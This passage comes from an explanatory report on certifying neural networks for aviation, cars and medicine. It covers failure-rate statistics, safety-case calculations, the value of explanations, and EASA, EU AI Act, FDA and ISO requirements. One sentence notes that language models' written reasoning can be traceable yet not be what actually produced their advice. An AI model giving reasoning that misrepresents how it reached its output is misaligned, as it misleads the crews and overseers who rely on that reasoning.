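This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than average drivers in those places, although the company's own employees produced it. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, and deaths are rarer still. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in America. At that rate, we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, so we can learn little from the number of deaths so far about whether driverless cars prevent them.

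Under the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles. If the fleet were actually 20% safer than human drivers, some deaths would occur, and it would take roughly four to five billion miles to show that it was safer at all. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year.

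Retraining makes the problem worse, because miles driven by the old network are only indirect evidence about the retrained one. Field evidence also comes after people have been exposed to the risk, so it cannot justify the first passenger journey.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence can confirm a very low failure rate, so a safety case divides the argument into claims that engineers can support separately. Cheng and colleagues suggest three changes to the usual argument for software. Engineers would link neurons to recognisable features instead of tracing requirements to code, add formal proofs to ordinary tests, and check the training data as carefully as a written specification. Before verifying the motorway networks, for example, the team confirmed that the data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre. The team could only partly link neurons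 to features.

A safety case for a landing network could start from the claim that a wrong position estimate will not cause a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests across the operational design domain show one dangerous estimate in 10,000 landings. A monitor misses one in 20 of these, and a comparison with other instruments misses one in 1,000. If the two checks fail independently, the rate of undetected dangerous estimates is

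1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 = 5 in a billion landings

Engineers could measure each of these rates in a reasonable time, though they could not measure the final rate directly. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If one dangerous estimate in 100 had a cause that also made both checks fail, such as an error in the runway database, the final rate would be at least one in a million, about 200 times the calculated rate. The safety case therefore needs evidence about shared causes, which more landings of the same kind may not provide.

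Formal verification can support this argument even if nobody can verify the image network. The program that compares the two position estimates is simple, and engineers could prove that it always rejects a difference above the limit. Coverage records would show the conditions in which the one-in-10,000 figure applies, and a monitor would reject estimates made in unfamiliar conditions. Long before anyone could measure the crash rate, field data from aircraft in service could reveal that one of the assumed rates was too optimistic.

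### What an explanation adds

An explanation can help engineers find out why something failed, which other evidence usually doesn't show. The ACAS Xu counterexample was an input for which the network gave bad advice, but it didn't show why. The researchers could add that input to the training data, but without knowing the cause they could not tell whether similar inputs would still fail. A crash rate is even less helpful, because it doesn't show whether two crashes had the same cause.

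Explanations can also reveal a failure that caused no harm. Only the emergency brake kept the robotaxi from hitting a cyclist. Crash statistics would not have included this near miss, but the robotaxi's concept layer revealed the planner's mistake. In a safety case, this would mean that one of two supposed protections was missing. The landing monitor offers a similar but smaller benefit, because it can list which runway features were absent when it rejected an image.

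Finally, explanations can suggest conditions to test, as the saliency maps did with the lettering on X-rays. Even people who think that tested reliability can be enough need some way to discover such conditions. If an explanation is wrong, a follow-up experiment will usually show it, so the mistake wastes some time but doesn't become part of the safety case.

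## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Engineers can use explanations for debugging, but the authority that approves a product may also want them in the safety case. Aviation has the most detailed guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for one kind of explanation for the people who build, certify and investigate a system, and another for the people who operate it.

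### EASA's objectives for engineers and investigators

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, the guidance that the Stanford landing study was meant to serve. The paper is not binding. It sets numbered objectives for companies seeking approval. Under many objectives, it lists "anticipated means of compliance", or ways a company could show that it has met the objective.

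Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 mainly cover explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The company lists everyone other than the end users who needs to understand the system, and states what each group needs. Explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the company documents the methods that will meet these needs. For image networks, EASA's examples include saliency maps and local approximations, the family of methods that includes LIME.

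EASA calls these examples illustrative and describes explanation methods as a key area of current research. The chosen methods are supposed to satisfy the stated needs, but EXP-03 has no test of whether they do. An assessor would therefore have no criterion in EXP-03 for rejecting a company's Guided Backprop maps, even though such maps hardly changed in one experiment when researchers randomised the network's weights.

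EASA also puts explanation later than the phrase "first step" suggests. It first asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that the company managed its data properly, controlled the training and verified the network's performance. EASA considers explainability impractical without this evidence. That order is sensible up to a point, since there is little use in explaining a network that performs badly, but engineers may need explanations to decide whether to believe the performance figures. Heat maps, for example, helped show that the COVID-19 networks' good test results were misleading. EASA allows for this by expecting explanation methods to support learning assurance too.

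Under EXP-04 to EXP-08, the system should indicate its confidence level and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits. EASA counts this as explainability, although a warning that, for example, the fog is thicker than in any test does not describe how the network reached its output.

Under EASA's EXP-09, the system's operation should be recorded for accident investigators. Recording should start no later than the system itself, and should let investigators reconstruct the inputs, the outputs and the crew's interactions with the system. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. EASA does not ask for a recording of the values inside the network. Investigators may not need one, because the company also has to archive the model and keep its results reproducible, so investigators could run the same version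 on the recorded inputs and produce explanations afterwards.

### EASA's objectives for pilots and controllers

The people who use a system need more explanation as it takes on more of the decision. At Level 1A, it only adds to what they perceive, for example by pointing out other aircraft, and EASA thinks the existing rules for cockpit design are enough. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, where the system might recommend an airport for a diversion. At Level 2, it works in a team with people, and at Level 3A, it acts independently unless someone overrides it. A Level 3B system has no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during operation, but engineers, authorities and investigators still need explanations at other times.

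EASA wants operational explanations to be clear and relevant. An explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might include the goal of an action, the factors the system used and how much weight each got, or the source of the weather data. Experienced users may need less detail than novices.

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. A system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and suggests giving it afterwards. In the moment, pilots would rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls latent explainability. This approach fits the limited evidence on time pressure better than requiring an on-screen explanation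 for every output.

EASA's advice about trust is harder to reconcile with the evidence. EASA suggests that users with little trust in a system might ask for more information, which could build their trust and lead them to accept its decision. In the dermatology experiment, written explanations made lay people more willing to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A designer who measured success by acceptance could therefore follow this advice and make over-reliance worse.

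EASA's objective EXP-17 comes closest to requiring faithfulness. For each relevant output, the company "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". The objective doesn't define validity, but a natural reading is that the explanation must be true of the system. EASA gives means of compliance for clarity, relevance, level of detail and timing, but none for validity, so a company may have no guidance on how to check whether an explanation is correct.

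EXP-17 contains nothing an assessor can count, but EASA is much more exact elsewhere in the same paper. It asks companies to evaluate a trained model's performance across all pairs of parameters in the model's operational design domain. If there are five parameters and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are ten pairs of parameters with 100 combinations of ranges each. An assessor can check whether the tests include all 1,000.

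*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Its maker intends crews to be able to trace its reasoning. But a crew could easily follow a traceable argument and still not know whether it produced the advice, as experiments with language models' written reasoning have shown.

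### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, and a second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to Ryan.

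In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and bans systems that keep learning while in service. These limits matter because EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. EASA is willing to allow such networks in less critical functions before anyone can fully explain them.

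The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most current image networks from such uses, however well they performed in tests. The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. That demand wouldn't necessarily exclude these networks, since a company might meet a safety target with monitors and independent checks.

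Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324, which had a target date of December 2026. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why the existing software standard, DO-178C, fits neural networks badly. One reason is that requirements are hard to trace to a network's weights, a problem Borg also raised. The paper also argues that networks break the standard's assumption of deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. This is less convincing, because a network with fixed weights can be made to behave deterministically, although requirements would still be hard to trace to its weights.

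EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a personal essay on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA has kept the distinction between explanations for engineers and explanations for operators. Where no person supervises the system, a separate "operational oversight system" could do so instead. That oversight system would presumably need signals it can check, such as confidence values, more than an explanation written for a person.

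The essay also describes a new idea called "net safety benefit". If a company shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, except where failure would be catastrophic. This would let the company provide less rigorous evidence because of the safety benefit, but it would not let the company trade accuracy for explainability.

The most recent statement is a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It says that users, organisations and authorities need information about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The principle is reasonable, but two assessors could apply it to the same heat map and disagree. The paper also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too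 little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA may not require any qualification for software tools that aviation companies use in their own work if someone fully and independently verifies the output, so in those cases checking the output replaces understanding how the tool produced it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

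The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, states that a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it, such as hospitals) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the accuracy that the provider measured, the metrics used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also include performance for specific groups "when appropriate", which could help a hospital spot a network that does badly on patients with untreated collapsed lungs.

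Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", so providers do not seem to have to add a post-hoc explanation to every black box. The article also does not require an interpretable model. Clear instructions about what a score means and when it is unreliable might be enough, although a future standard or court could read the general duty more strictly.

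Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These are abilities of people, so a provider can't demonstrate them by showing that the software has a heat map. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so it is unclear whether a result like Jabbour's would count as a failure.

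Patients and other affected people get little from either article. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but only for certain Annex III uses and only if the decision has serious effects on them.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, and *Article 113* now gives these dates:

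- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products under Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system on the market before its compliance date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore keep selling an older black-box system for years without meeting Article 13.

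The Act applies to aircraft and cars mostly indirectly, through their own safety rules, which is why EASA is writing AI requirements. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

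The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards could turn "interpret" into a test with a measure and a pass mark, or leave it as vague as it is now. Outsiders may have difficulty influencing that choice. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

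### American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied mainly on guidance. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles on the transparency of machine-learning medical devices. The principles cover communication with patients as well as with the clinicians who use a device. They call for clear information about the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. Because the logic is included only when available, a maker can follow the principles with a black box, provided it communicates the rest.

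The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 warned that explanation tools can mislead users if makers design them poorly, and it recommended testing them with the intended users in mind. That is closer to validation than anything in Article 13, but it was only a draft recommendation and set no standard for passing.

American law also gives some companies a reason to provide explanations. Certain software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so a network that detects collapsed lungs in such images would need the FDA's authorisation however good its explanations were.

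### ISO standards for cars and functional safety

ISO, the international standards organisation, divides the subject among several documents. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. For the most dangerous functions, it includes a target of fewer than one random hardware failure in 100 million hours. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera system that works as designed but fails to recognise a cyclist. Neither standard sets a comparable target for explanations.

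Two documents from 2024 deal with AI more directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety in general. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but does not set requirements. Both documents treat explainability, like robustness, as one of several properties that can support a safety argument. A carmaker can thus use explanations as evidence, but a safety case that relies on testing, monitoring and redundant sensors may not need them.

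### How the requirements compare

| Source | Status | Is an explanation required? | For whom? | Test of its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Guidance | Yes, though operators need none at Levels 1A and 3B | Engineers, authorities, investigators and operators | "Validity", with no method for showing it |
| EASA, 2025 proposal | Proposed rules | Explainability is one of the main elements | Mainly operators, in EASA's public statements | No pass mark in those statements |
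| EASA, September 2026 | Summary of its approach | Yes, at a level that depends on the context | Users, organisations and authorities | "Fit for the safety and operational context" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, with high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Outputs must be interpretable, but a separate explanation may not be necessary | Deployers and human overseers | None stated |
| FDA, 2024 principles and 2025 draft | Non-binding | Logic "when available" | Clinicians, patients and others | The draft recommends validation, without a pass mark |
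| ISO documents on cars and functional safety | Voluntary | No general requirement | Mainly developers and assessors | No numerical test |

None of these sources gives a numerical threshold for faithfulness. That is partly reasonable, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Infidelity, for example, usually gave shuffled explanations better scores than intact ones. But even without choosing a universal measure, regulators could require each company to validate its explanation method for the intended use, for example with the protocol described earlier. EXP-17 would be an obvious place for such a requirement.

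Regulators and standards also do not state how much accuracy a company may give up to make a system easier to understand. EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, so interpretability would not make a model acceptable if it missed a safety target. The harder choice is between two models that both meet the target. Suppose a landing system may produce at most ten dangerous position estimates in 100,000 landings. A black box produces two and an interpretable model produces five, but engineers can find and correct the interpretable model's faults more easily. Both would pass, and the company would have to decide whether easier correction is worth three more dangerous estimates per 100,000 landings.
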